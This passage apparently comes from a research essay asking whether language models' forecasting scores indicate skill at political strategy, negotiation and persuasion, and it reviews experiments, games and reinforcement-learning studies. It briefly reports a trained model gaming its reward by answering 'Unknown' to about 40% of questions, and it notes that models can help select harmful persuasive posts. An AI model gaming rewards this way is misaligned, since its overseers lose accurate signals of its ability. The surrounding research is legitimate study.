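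The models performed poorly partly because they lacked knowledge of the game. When Li and colleagues gave Sol analytical tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and its reaction to placebos fell to about 14% of its reaction to real edits. Language models have read far more about politics than about a modified version of Freeciv, so their failures in the game do not show that they would misjudge a concession to a political faction as badly.

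Li and colleagues also tested whether the models gave useful advice. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next played the game, and four adviser models, including Flash-Next itself, suggested changes to the player's plans at matched points in 36 worlds. The table compares the advised plans with plans the player had revised alone. The percentages show where performance on each kind of task falls between a baseline and an estimated ceiling.

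| Adviser | Ordinary forecasts | Traits and hidden rules | Effects of edits | Change in game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |

Kimi was the best forecaster of the four advisers but gave the least useful advice. Li and colleagues argue that good advice depends on skills that ordinary forecasting questions do not measure. Sol gave the most useful advice despite having the lowest overall score for predicting the effects of edits, so causal prediction doesn't explain the ranking either. Skill at inferring traits and rules fits the ranking best, although four advisers are too few to establish a general relationship.

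### Predicting the results of experiments on people

Outside games, researchers can use randomised experiments to score causal forecasts. If they decide by lottery who reads a message, people's circumstances do not affect who reads it, so there is no confounder like the weak economy in the election example. The difference between the groups' average answers then estimates the message's effect.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the predicted and actual values had a correlation of 0.85. Ashokkumar and colleagues published a later version in *Nature* in July 2026, which also found a strong correlation. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so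 the model was not simply recalling published findings.

Another study of a single large experiment gave a similar result. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's combined forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts.

These correlations make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. The economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones in the *Nature* study. If three messages change people's answers by 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation between the predicted and real effects is 1. A campaign could use those predictions to choose the best message, but not to decide whether it is worth the cost. taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen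 vorhersagen?* notes that human forecasters also overestimate effects, and that GPT-4 was considerably less accurate on 15 large studies that included field experiments.

Choosing the best message can be enough to gain influence. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set. Predicting the effects of posts is much closer to political strategy than predicting a share price, because the forecast directly informs a choice about how to influence people.

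Newer models can also predict the effects of economic programmes. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave six models the plans that economists had registered before their studies, nearly all of which were randomised experiments. The studies' results came out after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

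Vivalt's results are the best evidence here that language models can make accurate causal forecasts about real people. Neither recent news nor a market price can explain the accuracy. Base rates might explain it, since a model that has read about fifty cash-transfer schemes can guess well about the next one. Vivalt's comparison with the average of unrelated papers is too crude to rule out that explanation. In an older collection of studies, predicting each result from others on the same kind of programme and outcome gave a median error of 0.093 standard deviations, compared with Astra's 0.053. But the two sets of studies differ, so this does not show that Astra would have beaten that method on the same questions.

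Predicting a group's average response also differs from predicting one person's. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", AI models of particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views. A party leader usually has to persuade particular colleagues, who can respond strategically, unlike survey respondents, who have no reason to bluff. For example, a faction leader who receives one concession may hold out for another.

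### Scoring a forecast of someone's reply

A direct test would have a model predict how a person will respond to a move that the experimenters choose. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for such tests in 113 works on systems that model other agents. Only two works scored this kind of forecast in their main evaluation, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots. Neither used a language model, and a full check of the 25 language-model works found no such experiment. Jiang and Wang do not claim that their sample represents the whole field, but it suggests that researchers rarely test this ability.

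In one proposed experiment, a system negotiates with a person. At a chosen point, it can either concede one item or repeat its offer with a justification. The model records the chance that the person will accept after each move, and a coin flip decides which move the system makes. The model's forecasts then have to beat two simpler predictors. One uses the conversation but not the move, and the other uses only the average acceptance rate for each move.

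Both comparisons are necessary. If people accept 60% of concessions and 40% of justifications, a model could beat the predictor that isn't given the move just by learning those two averages. To beat the predictor that uses those averages, it has to infer something from the conversation, such as whether this person cares more about the item or about being treated fairly.

Success would still not show that the model can negotiate well, because the person's next reply is only part of a negotiation. In the tutoring study, a model that predicted learners' responses more accurately led to a teaching policy that earned a lower reward.

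## Correlations with tests of negotiation, strategy games and persuasion

The tutoring study is a single case, so it doesn't show whether models that forecast well are usually good at influencing others. To check, researchers could score many models on real-world forecasting questions and on negotiation, strategy games or persuasion, then correlate the results. No study seems to have done this, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from games in which models both forecast and act, such as CivWorldBench, where the best forecaster among the four advisers gave the least useful advice.

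### Forecasts and victories in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) scored language models on how well they predicted an opponent as well as how well they played against it. Three models took the roles of leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, predicts the opponent's next move, announces an intention, and then chooses an action, which may differ from the announced intention. Both sides move at the same time. The 30 possible moves have values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models receive only verbal descriptions of the moves. If a model predicts a major conventional operation (80) and the opponent chooses nuclear posturing (175), the forecast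 error is 95 points.

| Model | Average forecast error | All wins | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Over the whole tournament, the better forecasters won more often. But three models can finish in only six different orders, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The match also disappears when the games are divided by whether the scenario set a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, although its forecasts were much closer than Gemini's. With deadlines, Claude had the most accurate forecasts and the lowest share of wins. (Payne gives the same error figures once for the games without deadlines and once for the whole tournament, so it is unclear whether accuracy changed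 too.)

GPT-5.2 seems to have started winning because it became more willing to escalate. Its median highest move per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In the games without deadlines, it sometimes noted that its opponents would take restraint for weakness, but it held back anyway. A model can therefore read its opponent fairly well and still lose because of how it is inclined to act. However, the deadlines came with different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Luck also played a part in two of its wins against Gemini, where a random accident built into the simulation turned GPT-5.2's chosen move into all-out nuclear war.

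An average error also weights every turn equally, although some turns matter far more than others. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright.

The models' forecast errors are not strictly comparable either, because the models faced different opponents. Claude and GPT-5.2 each played six games against Gemini, which did what it had announced only half the time, while Gemini faced this opponent only when it played itself. GPT-5.2's average includes a 40-turn game against a copy of itself in which both sides were mostly passive, and passive moves are probably easy to predict.

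### The value of knowing an opponent's strategy

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how much prediction helps, by giving models a near-perfect forecast of their opponent as part of a larger tournament. A program generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards, so the models can't have memorised how to play them. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches in 50 of these games. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of paying a chip.

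In the experiment, models played against computer programs with fixed strategies. Some prompts included the program's complete strategy, so the model knew how its opponent would act in any situation, though not which cards it held. Knowing the strategy was worth an average of 0.72 chips per game. For five games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program, and they scored the models' play on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

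| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

(Scores slightly above 1 reflect sampling error.)

The two stronger models played almost perfectly once they knew the opponent's strategy, while Llama, an older and weaker model, did not improve on this measure. This suggests that a good forecast of the opponent helps only a player that can work out how to exploit it. The evidence is limited because Llama's scores are imprecise and the experiment as a whole found no clear sign that revealing the strategy helps strong models more than weak ones.

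In the main tournament, Shadarevian and colleagues also had a language model rate the players' written reasoning on 9,778 moves. Reasoning about hidden cards and planning ahead were associated with higher winnings in games that called for them, but reasoning about the opponent was not. The strongest models' lead over the weakest was largest where the best move depended on how the rest of the deal would unfold, and smaller where it depended on who the opponent was.

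Success in these games therefore seems to come more from planning than from social modelling, probably in part because every match was a single deal against an unidentified opponent. A politician who has dealt with a rival for years has much more evidence of how that rival behaves.

### The confound of general ability

If models that forecast well also negotiate well, general ability might explain both. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) had models haggle as buyers and sellers, and found that those with higher scores on standard benchmarks generally won more often and got better prices, though the relationship was not exact. Forecasting skill is also related to general ability, since scores in ForecastBench-Sim correlated about as strongly with a general index of AI ability as with real-world forecasting.

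A partial correlation estimates what two skills have in common beyond a third. If *F* is forecasting, *N* is negotiation and *G* is general ability, then

partial correlation = (r_FN − r_FG × r_NG) ÷ √[(1 − r_FG²)(1 − r_NG²)],

where r_FN is the correlation between forecasting and negotiation, and so on. Suppose forecasting and negotiation correlate at 0.60, which looks impressive, and each correlates at 0.75 with general ability. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 between them. The partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.5625) ÷ (1 − 0.5625), or about 0.09.

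In this example, forecasting scores would help predict which models negotiate well, but a general index would predict this better. The index alone accounts for 56.3% of the variation in negotiation scores, and adding the forecasting scores raises this only to 56.6%. For a website that tracks political ability, a forecasting benchmark would therefore add almost no information to a general one.

The partial correlation depends on how well the index measures general ability. If the index is noisy and correlates at only 0.67 with each skill, the partial correlation rises to about 0.27, even though the models are the same. Adjusting for general ability also removes some of the social modelling that researchers are looking for if understanding people is part of what makes a model generally able.

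Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether skill at their betting games carried over to other games. They built six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, and had ten models play them. The models' strength in the 50 betting games had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their combined strength in the new games. The partial correlation was still 0.90 after adjusting for scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

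This is good evidence that the games share something LMArena doesn't measure, though with only ten models the true figure could be anywhere from 0.34 to 1.00. The shared factor may not be social, since careful calculation over many steps would help in all the games. None of the tests involved forecasting real events, so the study is more useful as a template for a future test than as evidence about forecasters.

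### How strongly unrelated tests correlate

A correlation of 0.60 between forecasting and negotiation would be less striking if most pairs of tests correlated that strongly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, which included detecting sarcasm, recognising shapes from code and evaluating logical expressions. None tested forecasting or negotiation. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, or 0.48 after adjusting for model size.

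Kearns also used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain many scores. In a standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was related to model size. His preferred version let model size influence the underlying abilities and assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The biggest factor then accounted for only 41%, and the next for 36%.

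The curve seems to cause most of that difference, because a version with the curve but without size gave 41% and 37%. Researchers can therefore find one general ability or several, depending on how they model scores. Anyone who controls for general ability should repeat the calculation with different methods.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, most directly tested convergent and discriminant validity, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured, into four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety topics, such as bias and refusing harmful requests. Forecasting was not among them. They also left out tasks with more than one exchange, which excluded nearly all negotiation. They removed eight benchmarks that ranked models unreliably and compared the other 48.

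Tests of different capabilities often correlated as strongly as tests of the same capability. For example, scores on reasoning and knowledge tests did not separate into two abilities. This could be because Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, which they suggest doing in future work. But the method can detect real differences. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they scored well on tests with harmful requests and badly on tests with harmless ones.

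Some benchmarks seemed to measure something other than what their names suggest. In one version of a bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Researchers could similarly check whether ForecastBench scores correlate more strongly with scores on strategy tests or on mathematics tests.

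In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared format predicted a high correlation between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. A forecast is a single number, whereas a negotiation is a conversation, so scores on the two might correlate weakly even if both skills depended on understanding people.

### Predicting which ventures raise money

One forecasting study, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), did compare accuracy with other abilities. It used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. Each model predicted which project in every pair would raise more, with each pair presented in both orders. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the final results and ordered about 79% of pairs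 correctly. The best of three trained investors had a correlation of 0.45 and ordered about 60% of pairs correctly.

Csaszar and colleagues then compared the accuracy of 19 models with their scores on three standard tests. Converted to correlations, their results are about 0.57 for Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult expert questions), 0.30 for a coding test and 0.20 for a test of broad academic knowledge. Only the first was statistically significant. They conclude that foresight depends more on reasoning than on recalling facts.

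That conclusion is plausible but rests on few models, and the size of the effect depends on which tests the analysis includes. A one-standard-deviation increase in the exam score went with a rise of 0.15 in a model's rank correlation when the analysis included all three tests, but only 0.08 when it included the exam alone.

Forecasting what thousands of backers will pay for seems to require some understanding of people, yet models' accuracy was related to their scores on a test of expert reasoning that has little to do with backers. This fits the view that forecasting scores partly reflect general ability. The correlation doesn't rule out a separate social skill, because the test scores accounted for only about a third of the variation in accuracy between models.

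Much of the remaining variation may be noise. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 other projects, the two rankings of the models correlated at only about 0.54. With that reliability, even a perfect measure of the same skill should correlate with the results from one set of projects at only √0.54, or about 0.73.

The models in the study did not have to interact with anyone, although its title refers to strategic foresight. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that their task leaves out competitors and regulators who react to a decision. For example, a founder who copied the most promising project might find that three rivals had done the same.

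### Doubts about the games

Research on negotiation games gives some support to TakeOverBench's doubts about using games to test political strategy. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated an earlier study and found that the models' relative performance changed inconsistently between games. It also noted that a simple rule-based program could solve such a game, so a high score does not require bluffing or withholding information.

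Scores can also depend on features unrelated to the bargaining problem. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) kept the rules and incentives the same and varied only the language the models used. This changed the outcomes, and in one buying and selling game, negotiations took significantly longer in Punjabi than in English. A model's negotiation score may therefore reflect how it bargains in English rather than a general ability.

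Results also depend on the model's role and partner. In *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, no model achieved both the most efficient and the fairest results with every partner. In the bargaining games, people did much better than language models in one role and considerably worse in the other, although both roles had the same information. A tournament that gave each model only one role could therefore rank the models wrongly.

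Even in Diplomacy, where players make alliances and then move in secret, what players say is hard to connect with how well they do. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) trained programs to predict short-term success from the negotiation tactics in players' messages. The programs were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the more common outcome. Tactics seem to matter, but much of a player's success must depend on other things, such as the position on the board or the quality of the moves.

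In Payne's crises, the models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever made one, even when losing. A party leader who never conceded anything would have trouble forming a coalition, so a model's record in these crises may be weak evidence of its ability to form one.

Because of these problems, a low correlation between forecasting and game scores could mean either that forecasting skill doesn't help a model influence others or that the games are poor tests of influence.

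### A test that could settle the question

A better study would test both prediction and action on the same material and include similar tasks that do not involve people. Psychologists have long used similar designs, measuring each of several traits with each of several methods.

| | Predict | Act |
|---|---|---|
| With people | Will this faction accept the offer? | Persuade the faction to accept |
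| Without people | Will the river flood the road? | Plan deliveries around the flood |

If forecasting scores reflect social modelling, accuracy in forecasting factions should correlate more strongly with negotiation scores than accuracy in forecasting floods does. It should also correlate more strongly with negotiation scores than with scores on planning deliveries. If the correlations with negotiation were 0.60 for factions and 0.58 for floods, the difference would be so small that general ability, or general skill at forecasting, would more likely explain both. Comparing two kinds of forecast also reduces the problem of format, because both produce a single number.

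Forecasting questions can be matched especially closely to tests of persuasion. Researchers could ask a model to predict which of several messages will change people's minds most, then have it write its own message and test that on randomly chosen people. A model that can recognise an effective message might still be bad at writing one.

The forecasting questions should concern decisions that have not yet been made, and every model should read the same articles without seeing a crowd forecast. Each model should take both roles in the negotiations and negotiate with different partners, in more than one language, and with and without deadlines. To control for general ability, researchers should combine several tests, such as mathematics, coding and expert questions, because a single leaderboard is a noisy measure.

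The study would also need many models. With ten, a partial correlation of 0.09 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.61 to 0.71, which is almost useless. Researchers would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.5, and about 86 for one of 0.3. These figures assume that the models are independent, but versions of the same model are not, so the real numbers are higher. The 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested came from 31 families. Their data are public, so anyone who ran the same models on the four kinds of task could reuse their scores as a measure of general ability.

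Researchers should split each test in half and check that both halves rank the models in much the same order, because unreliable tests make correlations look weaker. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.54, like the Kickstarter rankings, a true correlation of 0.60 will appear as only about 0.32. Researchers should also check whether models that do well in the games get better results when they negotiate with real people over something those people care about. If the models do, and the tests are reliable, a low correlation between test and forecasting scores would be good evidence against using forecasting to measure political strategy.

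## Training on resolved forecasting questions

When researchers compare different models, general ability can explain why the better forecasters also negotiate better. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the same model before and after training it on resolved forecasting questions. If both its forecasts and its negotiating improved, the two skills would probably have something in common. If only its forecasts improved, a higher forecasting score would not be evidence of better strategy.

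### How the training works

Researchers give a model a question whose outcome they already know, usually with news from before the outcome. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. A scoring rule then turns the probability and the outcome into a reward, often the negative Brier score, so that higher is better. Reinforcement learning makes answers with high rewards more likely.

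When Turtel and colleagues compared scoring rules, they had the model answer each question eight times and measured each answer's reward against the average of the eight. For a simpler example with four answers, suppose the question is whether a government will carry out its threat to close a border, and the government doesn't.

| Forecast | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.145 |
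| 30% | −0.09 | +0.095 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.065 |
| 60% | −0.36 | −0.175 |

Training makes the reasoning behind the first two answers more likely and the reasoning behind the other two less likely, whatever that reasoning was. The 20% might come from noticing that a closure would ruin the government's own exporters, and the 30% from knowing that governments seldom carry out such threats, but training reinforces both. Over thousands of questions, training stops favouring arguments that were right by luck, but it still favours any habit that makes the probabilities more accurate on average, even if the habit involves no understanding of governments.

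In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Lee, Yang and colleagues argue that it is easier in forecasting than in other tasks for a model to earn rewards without learning to reason properly. They list this among the main difficulties of training models on forecasting questions.

### Reported gains

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier paper by Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the scoring-rule comparison, and academic co-authors. They trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on about 110,000 questions. They report that the average of seven of its forecasts scored 0.193, which was about as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1, and was better calibrated. In simulated betting it made $127, compared with $92 for o1. They attribute the extra profit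 to calibration, so a model that trades more profitably may not know more about events.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, wanted questions that a model could not get right half the time by guessing. They had language models write questions from about 248,000 news articles, mostly asking for names and places, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer, and training on uncleaned questions made the model worse. Cleaning left 52,183 questions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the trained model scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, but named the right answer only about a third of the time.

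In both projects, the model worked from information that others had gathered, so it could not learn to search. The same is true of the forecasting start-up Mantic's work, described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that Mantic's system does its research before training begins. Mantic's model then proposes scenarios that could lead to an event and gives each a weight.

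*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included searching in the training. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 1,028 events from Polymarket. The model forecast most events on several dates, each time searching an archive of news from before that date. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. As in the Good Judgment Project, the score covers all possible answers, and giving each the same probability would have scored 0.771. The crowd remained more accurate. The trained model typically gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it, up from about half before training.

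### What the model could have learned

A model trained on resolved questions could forecast better because it is better calibrated, has learned base rates for particular kinds of question, searches better, or has better models of the people and institutions involved. Only the last would support using forecasting scores as a measure of political strategy.

The example of the ten threats shows how much calibration alone can improve a score. Forecaster B gave a 60% probability to four threats, two of which the government carried out, and 30% to six others, none of which it carried out. Changing the 60% to 50% and the 30% to 0% improves B's Brier score from 0.158 to 0.100 and raises the Brier Index from 60.3 to 68.4. B has learned nothing new about the government and still can't tell which two of the four threats it will carry out.

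This correction uses hindsight, because it takes the new probabilities from the outcomes of the same ten threats, and it could easily fail the next year. If B made the same forecasts and the government carried out two of the first four threats and one of the other six, the corrected probabilities would score 0.200, slightly worse than the uncorrected ones, which would score 0.198. In training, a model has to learn its correction from earlier questions. If B had learned from thousands of earlier threats to change 60% to 45% and 30% to 5%, its score on the original ten would be 0.1025, almost as good as with hindsight.

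Recalibrating B leaves its discrimination at 0.060, but learning about the government could raise it. Suppose B came to understand what the government wanted and gave 80% to each of the two real threats, 20% to each of the two bluffs it had confused with them, and 0% to the rest. Its discrimination would rise to 0.160, and its Brier score would be 0.016.

Models may also learn base rates from training. Turtel and colleagues trained their 2026 models on 7,076 questions, 27% of which resolved yes. Always answering 27% would have scored about 0.204 on the test, worse than the untrained model's 0.186, so learning the base rate alone cannot explain the trained models' improvement. It probably contributed, though, because most of the improvement came from reduced bias.

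The amount of data also limits what a model can learn from outcomes. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide for customers of its training service, uses 1,024 questions and reports that most of the improvement comes during the model's first pass through them. The yes-or-no answers to 1,024 questions contain at most 1,024 bits of information, about as much as 128 characters of text. A model might also learn facts from news articles in the prompts, but it can learn little about particular politicians from the outcomes. Training on outcomes is more likely to change how the model uses what it already knows, which could include knowledge of politicians.

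### Separating search from judgement

Ye and colleagues measured two of these lessons separately. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training, then gave each set to several models that could not search. The table shows the resulting Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
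|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Every model, including those from other companies, did 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles GLM found after training, so training did improve the search. But given the same articles, the trained GLM beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Roughly four fifths of the total gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

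More than half of that part remained when the models had no articles. Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 from giving every answer the same probability, which suggests that it was overconfident. The trained model scored 0.765, about the same as giving equal probabilities, so training seems to have made it less confident when it had little information.

The trained model had a further advantage of about 0.024 when given articles. Ye and colleagues suggest that it made better use of them. A better understanding of the people in the news could partly explain this, as could better calibration when evidence is available.

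Another of their experiments shows how much the Brier score can depend on the training formula. Some developers divide each reward by the spread of rewards among the answers to the same question. In the experiment, this division made the model's probabilities too extreme and worsened its score, although the model picked the right outcome about as often as before.

### When the score becomes the target

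Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A forecasting score might have been a rough guide to political understanding when developers weren't trying to raise it. Once they train a model on it, the model will improve in whatever way raises the reward most easily.

Another forecaster, C, gives 65% to the two of the ten threats that the government carries out and 35% to the other eight, for a Brier score of 0.1225. C distinguishes the real threats from the others, and its score is rightly better than B's 0.158. After B learns the correction from earlier threats, its score improves to 0.1025 and beats C's, although C still understands the government better.

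Chandak and colleagues saw a model learn a shortcut of this kind on questions that asked for a name. They first used only a version of the Brier score as the reward, which gave 0 to any answer with zero confidence and an average of only 0.01 to a guess that was 10% likely to be right. The trained model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions. When they added a point for each correct answer, the same guess earned 0.11 on average, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

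ForecastBench's dataset questions are especially easy to train for, because a developer can use the templates and public data to generate thousands of old questions with known answers. Good Judgment calls the dataset questions an open-book exercise for AI teams.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three entries from the company Torchcast led the preliminary ranking on dataset questions in July 2026, using a combination of commercial models and models that Torchcast had trained. There is no evidence that Torchcast trained its models on the question templates. Doing so would not be cheating, because the model would become better at forecasting riot counts, though not necessarily at understanding the people involved.

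### Later answers and the reply about memory

Training on past events can also lead a model to memorise what happened. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model trained first on who will win an election and then on who will win the primaries, which it can answer by remembering the election result. Training on questions in date order prevents this, but by each question the model has already trained on the results of recent events, so it practises only short-range forecasts. Paleka and colleagues would prefer a method that penalises memorising events, but do not offer one.

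Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order, which suggests that seeing later answers did little harm in their case. However, they made such choices using only 207 questions. Ye and colleagues trained a model on forecasts from several dates before each outcome. It beat a version trained on one date per event by 0.072 on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 on those made within three days. Training in date order may favour short horizons, but other kinds of training can help with longer ones.

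Both teams tested their models only on events after the training period, so memorised answers do not explain the gains. However, the training could have made the models' general knowledge more current. Qwen3 often treated 2024 as the future, and its practice questions covered events up to April 2025. Information about who had recently taken office would help it answer questions about summer 2025 without improving its understanding of anyone's behaviour.

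### Which gains carry over

Training on resolved forecasting questions also made Chandak and colleagues' model better calibrated on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test factual, scientific and academic knowledge. This is good evidence that the model learned to judge its own confidence in general. These tests do not require modelling political actors, so the result supports the calibration explanation.

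Transfer between kinds of forecasting was weaker. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3 on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold and another on 20,000 questions that asked for a name or place. The copy trained on yes-or-no questions barely improved on questions that asked for a name or place, and the other copy did not improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Understanding a parliament should help a model with both kinds of question, such as naming the next prime minister and judging whether a particular candidate will win. However, the two training sets also covered different topics, which may partly explain the weaker transfer.

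Ye and colleagues also applied this training method to GLM-4.5-Air and had the trained model do its own searches. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their main test. The model used its research tools about 8 times per forecast, compared with 12 before training. The training supplied articles to the model and didn't prepare it to search for them. Ye and colleagues were comparing this method with their own rival method, so an independent test would be useful.

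On long-range questions, Chandak and colleagues' detailed results show 15% fewer logical inconsistencies on one measure and 4% fewer on another, although their summary gives 44% and 19%. Forecasts for an event and for its opposite became less consistent with each other on both measures.

The model also picked the right answer more often, which is the best sign that training improved more than its calibration. On validation questions from the *Guardian*, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 33.3% for world news and did not change for sport. A better understanding of governments would produce this pattern, but there were only 20 world news questions, so the rise amounts to between two and three more correct answers.

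One of the improved answers also had a simpler cause. The question was who would give Harvard a week to produce records about its exchange visitors. Before training, the model gave a 95% probability to Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, because the articles were about her. Late in training, it used a reference to the secretary of state in the question's background and gave 70% to Marco Rubio, the correct answer. This improvement came from reading the question more carefully, which doesn't require insight into either politician.

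Neither team tested negotiation, persuasion or strategy games. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that no one has yet tested whether the gains from training on questions made from news transfer even to expert forecasting tournaments and real-money trading.

### Before-and-after tests

The survey also proposes comparing a trained model with an untrained one whose forecasts are corrected by a separate calibration formula. Both would use the same base model, questions and amount of computing power. If the untrained model's corrected forecasts were just as good, training would have improved little beyond calibration.

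Researchers could add three tests and give each one to the model before and after training. The table shows the results to expect if the model learned only one thing.

| What training taught | New families of question | Choosing the better of two moves | Negotiation and strategy games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Better probabilities, same discrimination | No change | Little change |
| Base rates for templates | No change | No change | No change |
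| Better searching | Better, if the model can search | Better only if useful evidence is available | Little change |
| Better models of actors | Better discrimination on political questions | Better | Better |

For the first test, researchers should leave whole families of questions out of the training. For example, they could train a model on questions about riots, prices and sport, then test it on questions about coalition votes and ceasefire talks. Leaving out individual questions at random is not enough, because the model would still learn the base rate for each question template.

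The second test uses causal questions, such as whether a concession to faction A or to faction B would do more to help a bill. Researchers should score the choice as well as the probabilities. Language models tend to exaggerate the effects of actions, so a model's probabilities could become more accurate just because it had become more cautious. For example, applying the same correction to every forecast might lower the bill's chance of passing from 85% to 80% with a concession to faction A, and from 55% to 50% with a concession to faction B, but the model would still choose faction A.

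In the third test, the model trained on political questions negotiates and plays strategy games, neither of which it has trained on. Another copy should train for equally long on questions about rainfall and river levels, because any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model more careful or persistent, which would help it negotiate. If the copy trained on politics improved more over several training runs, this would be evidence that practice in political forecasting improves strategy.

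If neither copy negotiated better than the original model, the rise in the forecasting score would not reflect better strategy. The original model might already have been good at strategy, though, and gained nothing from the practice.
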